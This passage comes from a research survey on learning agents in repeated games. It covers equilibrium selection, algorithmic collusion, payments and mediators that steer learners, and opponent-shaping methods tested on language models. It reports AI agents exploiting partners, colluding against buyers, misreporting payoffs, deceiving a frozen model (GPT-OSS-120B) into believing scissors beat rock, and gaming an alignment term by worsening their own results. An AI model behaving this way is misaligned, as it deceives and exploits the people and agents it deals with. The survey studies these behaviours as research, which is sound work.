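Under this rule, players see only their own payoffs. Play begins with a long series of phases. In each phase, every player picks an action at random and mostly sticks to it, occasionally trying others for comparison. If another action would have given a noticeably higher payoff, the player signals discontent at the end of the phase. Otherwise it signals content with a probability that rises with its payoff. As in the mood-based rule, the probability that everyone signals content is the product of the players' individual probabilities, so it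 is highest at the approximate equilibrium with the highest welfare. Each player counts how often everyone signaled content when it had picked each action, then commits to the action with the highest count.

Unlike Marden and colleagues' theorem, this result bounds the players' total loss over T rounds compared with playing the best approximate equilibrium from the start. The bound grows like log T, plus a term proportional to T and to how often players try other actions within a phase. The players can also pass messages through a network whose links sometimes fail. The proof assumes that a single equilibrium is best, that the phases are long enough for accurate estimates, and that everyone follows the rule.

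The initial exploration can still take a very long time. In Kiremitci and Sayin's proof, its length grows with the square of the number of possible outcomes, which grows exponentially with the number of players. Their simulations had seven players with three actions each, or 2,187 possible outcomes. The equilibrium version ran for a million phases of 250 rounds each, and average welfare approached that of the best equilibrium.

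Communication doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, because the messages describe payoffs that nobody else can see. In the concert game, Kiremitci and Sayin's rule picks Bach if welfare is the sum of payoffs. Player 2 could signal discontent every time both players chose Bach, which would leave Stravinsky as the only equilibrium that both players ever approved. Player 2 would therefore gain by abandoning the learning rule, even though neither player would gain by switching concerts alone.

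*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) proposes a rule that favours the worst-off player. Each player forms a belief about how the others behave, plays a nearly best reply to that belief, and tests it against noisy observations of their actions. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player still sometimes draws a new one, but less often when its expected payoff is high.

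Under Wang and Wu's rule, one restless player can upset an equilibrium, and the player with the lowest payoff is the most restless. They prove that the stochastically stable states are therefore the approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player's expected payoff is highest. Under the mood-based rule, by contrast, play settles on an outcome only once everyone accepts it, so the sum of payoffs determines which outcome is selected. In a single-round version of the concert game, Wang and Wu's rule selects Stravinsky, where the lowest payoff is 2 instead of 1.

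This rule also rewards players who are hard to satisfy. Wang and Wu let designers choose how each player's restlessness depends on its payoff, and they note that making a player more restless can lead to equilibria that give it a higher payoff. If player 1 divided its payoffs by 5 before deciding how often to explore, the lowest values would be 0.8 for Bach and 0.4 for Stravinsky. The players would then settle on Bach, and player 1 would get 4 instead of 2. A player that controls its own learning rule could make this change itself.

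### Collusion against outsiders

An outcome that is good for all the players can still harm people outside the game. Suppose two firms with no costs each choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If each produces only 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. Together the firms gain 4, but the buyers' surplus falls from 32 to 18.

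Wang and Wu apply their rule to repeated competition of this kind. They prove that every stochastically stable outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than the lowest profit in the single-round equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come as close as desired to an equal share of what a monopoly would earn. This requires the firms to be patient, remember enough past rounds and observe each other's output accurately, and some joint choice of output must give all of them more than the equilibrium does. The firms must also restart the game repeatedly while they test their beliefs, which real competitors can't easily do. The rule doesn't require firms to maximise their joint profit. They collude because it picks the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off firm, without counting buyers, who aren't players in the game.

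In August 2024, the US Department of Justice took the software company RealPage to court, accusing it of helping landlords to raise rents in step through its pricing tools. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) cite this case as a reason to prevent collusion between learning agents. They call an outcome collusive if threats of punishment sustain it and it leaves a third party worse off than the single-round Nash equilibrium would. By this definition, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is collusion only if it harms someone outside the game.

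A threat works only if a player acts differently after the other defects. Sivachandran and Paleja measure this difference and subtract a proportional penalty from the agent's reward. They prove for two players that if the penalty is large enough, no equilibrium that relies on punishment can be a resting point of Q-learning. Their proof assumes exact knowledge of the agents' action probabilities, which in practice must be estimated from play. The method also nudges agents towards competitive play, and it substantially reduced collusion in simulations of price and quantity competition.

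The penalty would also discourage tit-for-tat, whose response to defection differs as much as possible from its response to cooperation. It would therefore remove the deterrent that makes cooperation incentive-compatible, whether or not the cooperation harms anyone. Firms that profit from collusion would have no reason to adopt the penalty voluntarily. It also wouldn't affect firms that keep prices high simply by learning slowly, because they don't retaliate.

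The table compares what the players must know under each approach with what the theorems guarantee.

| Approach | Information | Welfare guarantee | Incentive guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient learning equilibrium (Brafman and Tennenholtz) | Both players' actions and payoffs | About as much for each as in a single-round Nash equilibrium, or the highest total if side payments are possible | Any gain from deviating soon becomes negligible |
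| The same, when payoffs are identical | Own actions and payoffs | Highest total | Nobody gains by deviating |
| Mood-based rule (Marden and colleagues) | Own actions and payoffs | Highest total in interdependent games as ε approaches zero, with no time limit | None |
| Any completely uncoupled rule (Shah and Marden) | Own actions and payoffs | If it secures the highest total in every finite interdependent game… | …then some player in some game gains by deviating |
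| No-regret learning (Anagnostides and colleagues) | Hardness result holds even if players know the whole game | Getting close to the best coarse correlated equilibrium takes about n rounds in the worst case | No single action would have done much better in hindsight |
| Content and discontent messages (Kiremitci and Sayin) | Own actions and payoffs, plus messages | Best approximate equilibrium, with a bound on losses | Nobody gains much by changing actions, but misreporting can pay |
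| Belief testing (Wang and Wu) | Own payoff function and signals of others' actions | Approximate equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player | Nobody gains much by changing policies, but exploring more can pay |

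## Can payments lead learners to a better equilibrium?

Apart from Brafman and Tennenholtz's rules with side payments, the methods discussed so far take the players' rewards as fixed. This is why LOLA can't produce cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where player 2 gains 1 by defecting whatever player 1 does. A promise to pay player 2 more than 1 for cooperating would remove that gain. The money has to come from another player, a common pool or an outsider.

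### Learning what to pay

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) present a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which observes the other agents' actions and decides how much reward to give each of them. Let θⱼ be the parameters of agent j's policy and ηᵢ those of agent i's incentive function. After a game, agent j adds the rewards it received to its own and takes a policy-gradient step from θⱼ to θ̂ⱼ. The agents then play again, and agent i moves ηᵢ in the direction

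Σⱼ (∇θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ (slope of Vᵢ in θ̂ⱼ) − α ∇(rewards that i gave),

where ∇ is taken in ηᵢ, Vᵢ is agent i's own return in the new game, and α sets how much giving costs.

The two factors in the sum match those in LOLA's shaping term. One describes how agent i affects agent j's learning step, and the other how that step affects agent i's return. But a LOLA agent has to earn rewards and shape its opponent with the same policy, while a LIO agent can shape others without changing how it plays. A LIO agent also waits for the recipient's update instead of predicting it.

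In the prisoner's dilemma with Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, suppose player 1 pays player 2 η_C for cooperating and η_D for defecting. Player 2 then earns η_C − η_D − 1 more by cooperating than by defecting. Player 1 earns 2 more if player 2 cooperates, so player 1's updates raise η_C and lower η_D until player 2 learns to cooperate. Yang and colleagues use this argument to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

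However, the proof ignores the cost of giving rewards, and the matching experiment removed that cost by setting α to 0. When a LIO agent played an ordinary policy-gradient learner, it got the learner to cooperate but defected itself. The total reward was near −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation.

LIO also solved Escape Room, a game in which one player must give up 1 point to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best total of 9 over 20 runs. Ordinary learners with a "give reward" action succeeded only in some runs. A gift changes the recipient's behaviour after later updates, which is too late to affect the giver's return in the same game. In Clean Up, one LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The cost weight there was only 0.0001. A large weight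 can drive the gifts to zero before the agents learn what effect the gifts have.

A LIO agent needs the recipients' parameters, or their observations, actions and rewards to fit a model. Recipients also can't refuse a gift.

### Training a mechanism on simulated learners

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) train an agent they call a mechanism, which can set rules for others as well as play against them. Training has two loops. In the inner loop, the mechanism's policy stays fixed while simulated participants start from random policies and learn by gradient steps. In the outer loop, the mechanism changes its policy to raise its total return over all of the participants' learning. It can do this by differentiating through all their updates or, like SHAPER, by using evolution strategies.

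The mechanism acted only as a player in 12 two-player matrix games, where it did as well as the best of several standard strategies, and clearly better in the prisoner's dilemma. In another test, it controlled payments. Four participants with unequal endowments chose how much to put into a pool, which grew by 60%, and the mechanism divided the proceeds to maximise their average welfare. If the proceeds were split equally, a participant would get back only 0.4 units for each unit it contributed, so it would do best by contributing nothing.

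The trained mechanism produced higher welfare than an equal split, a random split and two proportional splits. But dividing the pool in proportion to contributions already returns 1.6 for each unit contributed, so contributing everything is the best choice. The trained mechanism's advantage in simulation must therefore come from how quickly the simulated participants learned, since only their first ten learning steps counted. The mechanism also did better than the alternatives with groups of four people, although Balaguer and colleagues had to discard 39% of the responses because participants dropped out.

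### Why self-interested players would pay

LIO builds the ability to pay into the agents, but their owners might not want them to use it. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) models the owners' choice as a two-stage game. Each owner first sets a payment policy, which fixes how much its agent will pay every other agent after each outcome. No-regret agents then play the underlying game for many rounds under these fixed policies, counting the payments as part of their payoffs. The owners care about their long-run average payoffs.

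Without payments, no-regret agents defect in the dilemma and get −2 each. Suppose player 1's agent pays 1.1 whenever player 2's agent cooperates. The payoffs become:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −2.1, 0.1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | −1.1, −1.9 | −2, −2 |

Player 2's agent now does better by cooperating whatever player 1's agent does, while player 1's agent still does better by defecting. The agents settle on payoffs of −1.1 for player 1 and −1.9 for player 2. Both players gain, and the total rises from −4 to −3, compared with −2 if both cooperated. To make this an approximate equilibrium of the payment game, player 1 also has its own agent pay a very large sum whenever it cooperates, which stops player 2 from buying that agent's cooperation.

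Let T be a lone defector's payoff, S a lone cooperator's and P each player's payoff from mutual defection. The payer must offer slightly more than P − S, so paying is worthwhile if T + S exceeds 2P. Under the same condition, a learner that always defects starts giving in to Press and Dyson's extortioner. *Paying to Do Better* (2024), an earlier version of Kolumbus and colleagues' paper, sets S = 0 and P = 1, so T must be more than twice P, which is the "factor of 2" in their result. Adding 3 to every payoff in the example puts it in this form, with T = 3, and the players' total payoff rises from 2 to 3 out of a possible 4.

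The earlier version states that no payment is profitable if T is 2 or less, but paying for mutual cooperation can be. Suppose T is 1.9 and mutual cooperation gives each player 1.8. Player 1 can pay player 2 just over 0.1 for cooperating, and can make its own agent cooperate by requiring the agent to pay a large sum whenever it defects. Player 1 then gets almost 1.7 instead of 1.

A theorem in the later version shows that a player can profitably pay for an outcome if the total payoff rises by more than the other players' combined claims. A player's claim is what it could get by best-responding to the new outcome, minus what it gets now. Here the total rises by 1.6 and player 2's claim is 0.9, so player 1 gains 0.7.

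For the symmetric dilemma, Kolumbus and colleagues describe only equilibria in which one player pays. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, however, both players can pay each other 1.1 for cooperating. Both agents then cooperate, the payments cancel, and each player gets −1. Neither player can gain more than 0.1 by changing its payment policy, and payments closer to 1, but still above it, lower that limit. Payments between players can therefore bring full cooperation here, but the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the players would choose.

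If the best outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, some player can bring it about at almost no long-run cost. Suppose that in a Stag Hunt, each player gets 5 if both hunt stag, a player who hunts stag alone gets −5, and hunting hare gives 2. One player can have its agent pay the other player a large sum whenever the agent hunts hare. The agent soon stops hunting hare, its partner learns to hunt stag too, and the payments end. The player has used the payments to commit itself to hunting stag, much like a Stackelberg leader.

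In two-player games, both players do at least as well in every equilibrium of the payment game as they would without payments, because either player can return what it receives and stop paying. Third parties, such as the seller in an auction, can still lose. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The buyer who values the item most can pay its rivals a tiny amount for bidding zero, which reduces the seller's long-run revenue to zero in an approximate equilibrium. In a first-price auction between two buyers who value the item at 1 and 0.5, the first buyer does best by paying the second 0.25 whenever the second bids zero. The first buyer's average gain rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and the second's rises from 0 to 0.25. Nearly all bids stay below 0.25, whereas without payments they would approach 0.5.

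### Steering by an outsider

A mediator outside the game could also pay the players. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) ask how much it would have to spend to lead no-regret learners to a Nash equilibrium of its choice. In the Stag Hunt, the mediator could promise 7.1 to a player who hunts stag alone and 0.1 to each player when both hunt stag. Hunting stag then always gives a higher payoff than hunting hare. Once both players hunt stag, the mediator pays each of them only 0.1, and it can make this payment smaller if the game lasts longer.

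For a single-round game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the general scheme pays each player who takes the target action a small bonus α, plus 1 if another player departs from the target. Each time a player departs from the target, its regret grows by at least α. If its regret over T rounds is at most about √T, it departs in at most about √T/α rounds. The mediator's average payment is therefore around α + 1/(α√T), ignoring constants that depend on the game. Setting α to T^(−1/4) makes both terms shrink at that rate, to about 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million.

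The total payment still grows without limit, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed budget is always enough, because learners can return to a bad equilibrium once the money runs out and still have low regret. In games with several moves, a mediator that sees only the moves actually made may also need to offer larger individual payments as T grows, and its average payment then falls only as T^(−1/8). If the mediator can also recommend actions, it can steer players to correlated equilibria such as the traffic light in Chicken.

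Payments can shrink toward zero only if the target outcome is already an equilibrium. Cooperation is not an equilibrium of the single-round prisoner's dilemma, so to sustain it, the mediator would have to pay each player more than 1 every time the game is played. The total exceeds the 2 that cooperation adds to the players' combined payoff before payments.

### When the mediator doesn't know the payoffs

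Zhang and colleagues assume that the mediator knows the players' payoffs. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. Their mediator knows the rules of the game, the probabilities of chance events and its own objective. After each round it sees only the moves made and the final outcome.

The mediator learns about players' payoffs by offering them money. If an action earns a player 0.3 less than its best action, a no-regret player will eventually choose it most of the time if the mediator adds 0.4, but rarely if the mediator adds 0.2. By testing pairs of payments, the mediator can narrow down the difference in payoff. Meanwhile, it pays the other players enough to keep their actions nearly constant. The number of rounds needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

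Paying players can be expensive. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) describes a game in which one player has an action that sets everyone else's payoff to zero. To learn anything about the other players, the mediator has to pay that player in every round not to take this action.

Yorulmaz and Başar's algorithm uses about T^(3/4) of the T rounds to learn payoffs. In the remaining rounds, it recommends actions, pays players for following them and moves its recommendations towards the equilibrium the mediator prefers. With high probability, the gap between the players' behaviour and the behaviour the mediator prescribes shrinks as T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, and so does the mediator's shortfall from its best equilibrium. Average payments shrink more slowly, as T^(−1/8), which is still 0.1 after 100 million rounds, ignoring constants.

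The mediator labels each round with a context, and the result assumes that every player keeps separate learning records for each context and has low regret within each. This assumption is unusual, and an ordinary learner that carries its experience from one kind of round to another may not meet it. In simulations of a Stag Hunt and a simple form of poker, the gaps and payments fell as predicted, but the graphs leave out the rounds used for learning payoffs.

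### What mechanism design rules out

The players must also respond honestly to the tests. In the asymmetric concert game, player 2 could gain by acting as though it valued Stravinsky more than it does. The same pretence would work on a mediator that aims for the highest total payoff and learns the players' payoffs from how they respond to its offers. A no-regret learner wouldn't do this, but its developer could choose a different learning rule.

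Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on what payments can achieve when people have private information. In their 1983 model, a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, and either could turn out to value it more. In general, no mechanism can meet all four of these conditions:

- Efficiency: they trade whenever the buyer values the item more.
- Budget balance: nobody outside the trade adds or removes money.
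- Voluntary participation: neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Incentive compatibility: each does best by reporting honestly if the other does.

Suppose the buyer values the item at 0.8 and the seller at 0.3. If the price depends on both reports, the buyer has a reason to understate its valuation and the seller has a reason to overstate its own. A mechanism can remove both incentives by charging the buyer the seller's reported valuation and paying the seller the buyer's. The buyer then pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8, so an outsider has to cover the difference of 0.5.

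In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) point out that the theorem doesn't rule out meeting the conditions approximately. For instance, if both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best mechanism that meets every condition except efficiency still achieves about 84% of the possible gains from trade. D3C lets learning agents share their rewards. If both players in the dilemma give each other half of their rewards, each gets the average, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does. As they learn, agents keep their shares while their results improve and change them otherwise. The method guarantees budget balance, but Gemp and colleagues rely on design choices and experiments for the other three conditions.

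The theorem also doesn't apply when everyone knows the payoffs, so two players in the dilemma could pay each other for full cooperation without outside money. With private payoffs, a platform or government that values the outcome could cover the deficit. Without such a backer, the players must give up honest reporting, voluntary participation, or some of the gains. A government can make participation compulsory by collecting the money as a tax.

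## Do the results hold in independent tests, larger games and language model agents?

Most results for shaping agents come from the researchers who developed them, who also chose the games and training partners. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues published a tournament between several shaping methods. It is an independent test of the older methods, but the winner, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), was the organisers' own entry.

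### Learning a learning rule

Unlike LOLA's hand-derived update, DUOS's learning rule is a neural network. In matrix games, the agent has a memory-one policy, which sets its probability of cooperating in each of five situations. After each match of 20 rounds, the network receives these probabilities, along with how often each situation arose, how often the opponent cooperated in it and what the agent earned in it. The network also receives the agent's own payoffs, but never the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule. It then outputs five numbers that raise or lower the agent's probabilities of cooperating.

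Lee and colleagues trained the network on simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. They added noise to the network's outputs and reinforced changes that led to higher rewards in the rest of the lifetime, so they did not have to differentiate through the opponent's learning. The first opponents were copies of DUOS, naive learners, and agents that almost always took the same action. Later opponents included agents trained to exploit DUOS.

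In the tournament's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. By the fiftieth match against DUOS, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. The naive learner averaged 0.90 over the 50 matches, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. When the researchers reran the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore gets its partner to cooperate by continually changing its own policy, much as M-FOS does.

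Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the whole lifetime, and copies from separate training runs behaved similarly. But whenever DUOS trained against a copy, each copy was trained on the average of both players' rewards. Its cooperation with itself is therefore weak evidence that self-interested training leads to cooperation.

### The tournament

A method's score in each game was its average reward against all the other entrants. Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best entrant in each game got 1 and the worst got 0. Only four methods played all five games:

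| Method | Dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.815 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.391 |

DUOS won without an information advantage. In the matrix games, DUOS and SHAPER saw only the play, while M-FOS and the naive learner received the opponent's current policy after each match.

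In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned on the dilemma. The Coin Game has too many situations for that rule, so the researchers trained another, which could only multiply ordinary policy-gradient steps by a factor between −1 and 1. The learned factor was about 1 in every situation, so DUOS acted as an ordinary policy-gradient learner in that game, and its third place among five entrants doesn't reflect any shaping.

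The rankings also depend on which other methods take part. The researchers added SHAPER to the Chicken tournament after computing the first scores. Although neither DUOS nor the naive learner had changed, DUOS fell from first to third, while keeping its overall lead, and the naive learner rose from fourth to second.

Before SHAPER was added, the researchers tried a version of DUOS that had trained on Chicken itself. It earned 2.11 per round instead of 1.81, so a developer who cared only about their own agent's reward would have preferred it. But it came third instead of first. It gave way to opponents that went straight, which raised M-FOS's score from 1.60 to 2.31.

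### When different shapers meet

The tournament is also a rare test of how shapers treat unfamiliar partners, and in the dilemma they did badly. Eight of the nine entrants were shapers, counting two versions of M-FOS, so there were 28 pairings between different shapers. In 21 of these, the two players' average reward was below 2 per round, closer to mutual defection than to mutual cooperation. M-FOS and SHAPER, for example, earned 1.42 and 1.35 against each other. The most cooperative pair, DUOS and LOLA with opponent modelling, earned 2.58 and 2.76. These averages include the early matches, when the agents had learned little about each other.

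Many of the shapers also failed to cooperate with copies of themselves. On a scale where DUOS's result against its copy is 1 and the worst entrant's is 0, LOLA with opponent modelling scored 0.43, SHAPER 0.33 and M-FOS 0.01, while the naive learner scored 0.03. These failures were due more to training than to the methods. M-FOS had trained only against naive learners. After training on its original curriculum, which also includes another M-FOS agent, M-FOS and its copy earned 2.99 each, slightly more than DUOS and its copy did. In Stag Hunt, where shapers have no conflict over the best outcome, SHAPER and M-FOS did better with their copies than any other entrant did with its own.

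### Which results could others reproduce?

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for each method. They wrote down the criteria for passing in advance, except for one follow-up test of COALA-PG. One method, Reciprocator, gives an agent extra rewards that depend on its opponent's returns.

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, exact gradients | Average reward of a pair in the dilemma | −1.04, compared with −1.06 originally |
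| M-FOS | Rewards of M-FOS and a naive learner in the dilemma | About −0.48 and −2.18, compared with −0.51 and −2.14 |
| SHAPER | Reward in the dilemma after training on shorter trials | 2.97, just below the pass mark of 3.15 |
| Reciprocator | Shaping in the dilemma | 0 of 8 runs with the published formula, 8 of 8 with the released code |
| COALA-PG | Training against naive learners only | Passed |
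| COALA-PG | Training in a mixed population | 0.035, compared with a pass mark of 0.5 |
| LOQA | Learning the published policy in the dilemma | 1 of 3 runs with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the code's |
| Advantage Alignment | Learning the published policy in the dilemma | 0 of 6 runs |

The researchers excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment from the tournament. The two methods' failures don't prove the original results wrong. The Advantage Alignment paper had no released code for this experiment and didn't state its payoffs, so Lee and colleagues tried two sets of payoffs and rebuilt the method on LOQA's code. A fault in that code could have affected both methods. The tests also covered only the repeated dilemma, not the larger games in which both methods had done well.

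COALA-PG's failure matters more for the theory of mutual shaping because its mixed-population experiment was the main evidence that agents with memory of earlier episodes move from extortion to cooperation when they train with both naive learners and each other. This method had no released code either. Weis and colleagues found a similar route to cooperation with other training methods, but their study shares three authors with the COALA-PG paper. COALA-PG came last in the tournament's dilemma, where the version used had been trained only against naive learners.

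### Language models that shape each other's learning

In October 2025, Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether language models could also shape learners. Both players used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and chose each action by producing a single token. The shaper's prompt contained the actions from the last round and a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far in the trial. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, and the players updated on the same schedule as in SHAPER's training.

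After training, each pair played 100 games. Besides Chicken, where the shaper consistently went straight, the researchers tested these games:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper when both cooperate | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

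The shaper helped its partner in Stag Hunt, where their interests aligned, and exploited it almost completely in the ordinary dilemma. The bonus in the last game made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome. When the researchers instead gave the shaper the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate while its partner defected.

In the ordinary dilemma, the shaper exploited its partner just as thoroughly whether the partner's initial probability of cooperating was about 25%, 50% or 75%. Similar changes to the partner's starting policy made little difference in matching pennies and Chicken. However, the researchers trained a new shaper for each partner, so they didn't test whether a shaper could handle a partner it hadn't trained with. They also didn't pair two shapers or let the agents talk.

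### Advantage Alignment for language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent playing a copy of itself. All the models learned greedy strategies in all three games tested. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated fairly often at first but learned to defect, even though the prompts called the actions A and B to disguise the game.

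In the most complex game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want to keep. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. Afterwards they see each other's hands and claims, so they can punish a lie in the next round. If the winner of each round takes every coin, each player averages 50 per round. If both always claim everything, each averages 27.5.

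Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent more likely to benefit a partner after the agent has done well and less likely after it has done badly. The table compares the resulting agents with greedy agents, trained on their own rewards, and cooperative agents, trained on the sum of both players' rewards. Each entry is an average over eight training runs, with the row player's reward first.

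| | Greedy | Cooperative | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 27.5, 27.5 | 50.6, 17.5 | 30.0, 26.2 |
| **Cooperative** | 17.5, 50.6 | 49.9, 49.9 | 37.1, 44.9 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2, 30.0 | 44.9, 37.1 | 41.6, 41.6 |

Suppose two developers each choose one of these agents and can't change it afterwards. If one chooses Advantage Alignment, the other does best by choosing it too, so two Advantage Alignment agents are an equilibrium. Two greedy agents are also an equilibrium. Two cooperative agents earn the most together, but they are not an equilibrium. The choice therefore resembles a Stag Hunt, though a developer loses little by choosing Advantage Alignment when the other agent is greedy.

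Training was unstable, which the averages don't show. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which means the other six averaged about 46 with their copies. The method also failed with the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, whose output became malformed in all three runs. The researchers had to adjust the strength of the alignment term for each game, because when it was too strong, agents could increase the term by making their own results worse.

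In the repeated dilemma, the full method earned an average of 2.96 out of 3 over three runs, compared with 1 without the alignment term. This supports the result that Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce with smaller networks, but it isn't independent confirmation, because several of the method's inventors also worked on the language model study.

The researchers also froze some agents and trained new ones to exploit them. In Trust-and-Split, a learner began to exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps, partly by convincing it that scissors beat rock. Another learner exploited GPT-5 nano in a single run. Both targets are 2025 models run at low reasoning effort, so stronger models may be harder to deceive. Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, new learners found no profitable way to cheat and learned to cooperate.

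This test used learners that hadn't taken part in the original training, so it is better evidence of robustness than pairing an agent with its own copy. But the researchers didn't pair Advantage Alignment agents from separate runs. LOLA agents from separate runs could fail to coordinate when several good arrangements were possible, whereas Trust-and-Split has only one obvious arrangement.

Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate without any shaping term, because they already adapt to partners within a conversation and have trained on many kinds of behaviour. That background wasn't enough for the greedy Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents when they trained only against themselves, and adding earlier versions of the same agent as partners didn't help. Neither study trained language models with the wide range of partners that Weis and colleagues used for their smaller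 networks.

### Companies and investors

Language model experiments have so far involved only two players, while the climate investment study that Duque and colleagues published in February 2026 involves eight companies and investors. In each year of the 100-year simulation, the companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and the investors decide which companies to fund.

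The researchers prove for a simplified version that selfishness causes a dilemma only if climate spending is moderately effective. Spending that does too little isn't worthwhile even for the group, while each company gains on its own from spending that does enough. The simulator's designers chose the default effectiveness so that spending $2.3 trillion a year would limit warming to 1.5°C. The study's main results assume that spending is 70 times as effective as that, which makes them a poor guide to actual policy.

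Even there, the gains may not come from overcoming selfishness. The Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than the PPO agents and spent the least on climate protection, yet both ended with the same climate risk. The PPO agents spent too much, whereas selfish agents in an ordinary dilemma would spend too little. The Advantage Alignment agents seem to have done better by spending at the right times and sharing the cost.

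With total starting capital held constant, Advantage Alignment reached similar wealth in groups of up to ten agents, while PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards fell behind once there were more than two companies and two investors. But all the companies in the Advantage Alignment runs shared one set of parameters, and all the investors shared another. Rival firms would train their own agents, which could learn conflicting ways to share costs.

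Duque and colleagues also suggest why Advantage Alignment finds cooperative outcomes. Early in training, an agent's estimates of future reward lag behind its improving policy, so its results usually exceed those estimates. The alignment term then favours actions that benefit others, almost as if the agent were training on the sum of rewards. This bias fades as the estimates improve. But the bias can't be the whole explanation, because Piche and colleagues measured each game's return against the average of similar games, which makes the advantages average exactly zero, and their agents still learned to cooperate.

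### Hidden payoffs and practice partners

Advantage Alignment needs the other players' rewards during training, which competing firms may not reveal. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the agent's own rewards. The agent learns how valuable each pair of actions is to itself and predicts how its partner will respond to each of its actions. To estimate what an outcome is worth to the partner, the agent swaps the two actions and looks up what it would earn in the partner's position.

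The agent adds this estimate to its own value to learn a cooperative policy and subtracts it to learn a punishing one. It starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what it would have done in the partner's place. When the total passes a threshold, it punishes the partner for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again.

In a repeated dilemma where the highest possible total was 6, two PPO learners earned a total of 2. When a PPO learner played against the new agent, the total rose to 5.99, even when both learned from scratch. The agent needed to punish, since with only the cooperative policy it earned 0.7 while its partner earned 3.7. In the simplified version of Clean Up, the total rose only from 14 to 16, or to 18 without punishment. Even these gains are uncertain because results varied widely between the five runs.

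Swapping places works only if the players' payoffs have a similar structure. The method still worked when Morri and colleagues changed the sizes of one player's payoffs, but they kept the order of the outcomes the same. In the asymmetric concert game, player 1 gets 4 from Bach and would assume that player 2 does too, although player 2 gets only 1. The method also handles only two players. In a larger group, the agent would have to work out who had defected before it could punish anyone. Souly and colleagues had also found that a single shaper's advantage fades as the group grows.

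The amount of computing that shaping requires varies widely. For language models, a run with Advantage Alignment took as long as one with ordinary reinforcement learning. Run times ranged from 6 hours on one graphics processor for the dilemma to 48 hours for Trust-and-Split. Methods that train on whole courses of learning require far more games. For the dilemma, M-FOS trained on about four million lifetimes of 100 matches each. DUOS used about one million, not counting the games used to train its exploiters.

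DUOS trains only against simulated partners, and what it learns carries over to only some real ones. It still exploited the naive learner in the tournament, which took steps at least 2.5 times as large as any DUOS had trained against. Against POLA, a shaper it had not trained against, DUOS averaged 1.28 per round in the dilemma, only slightly more than the score for mutual defection.
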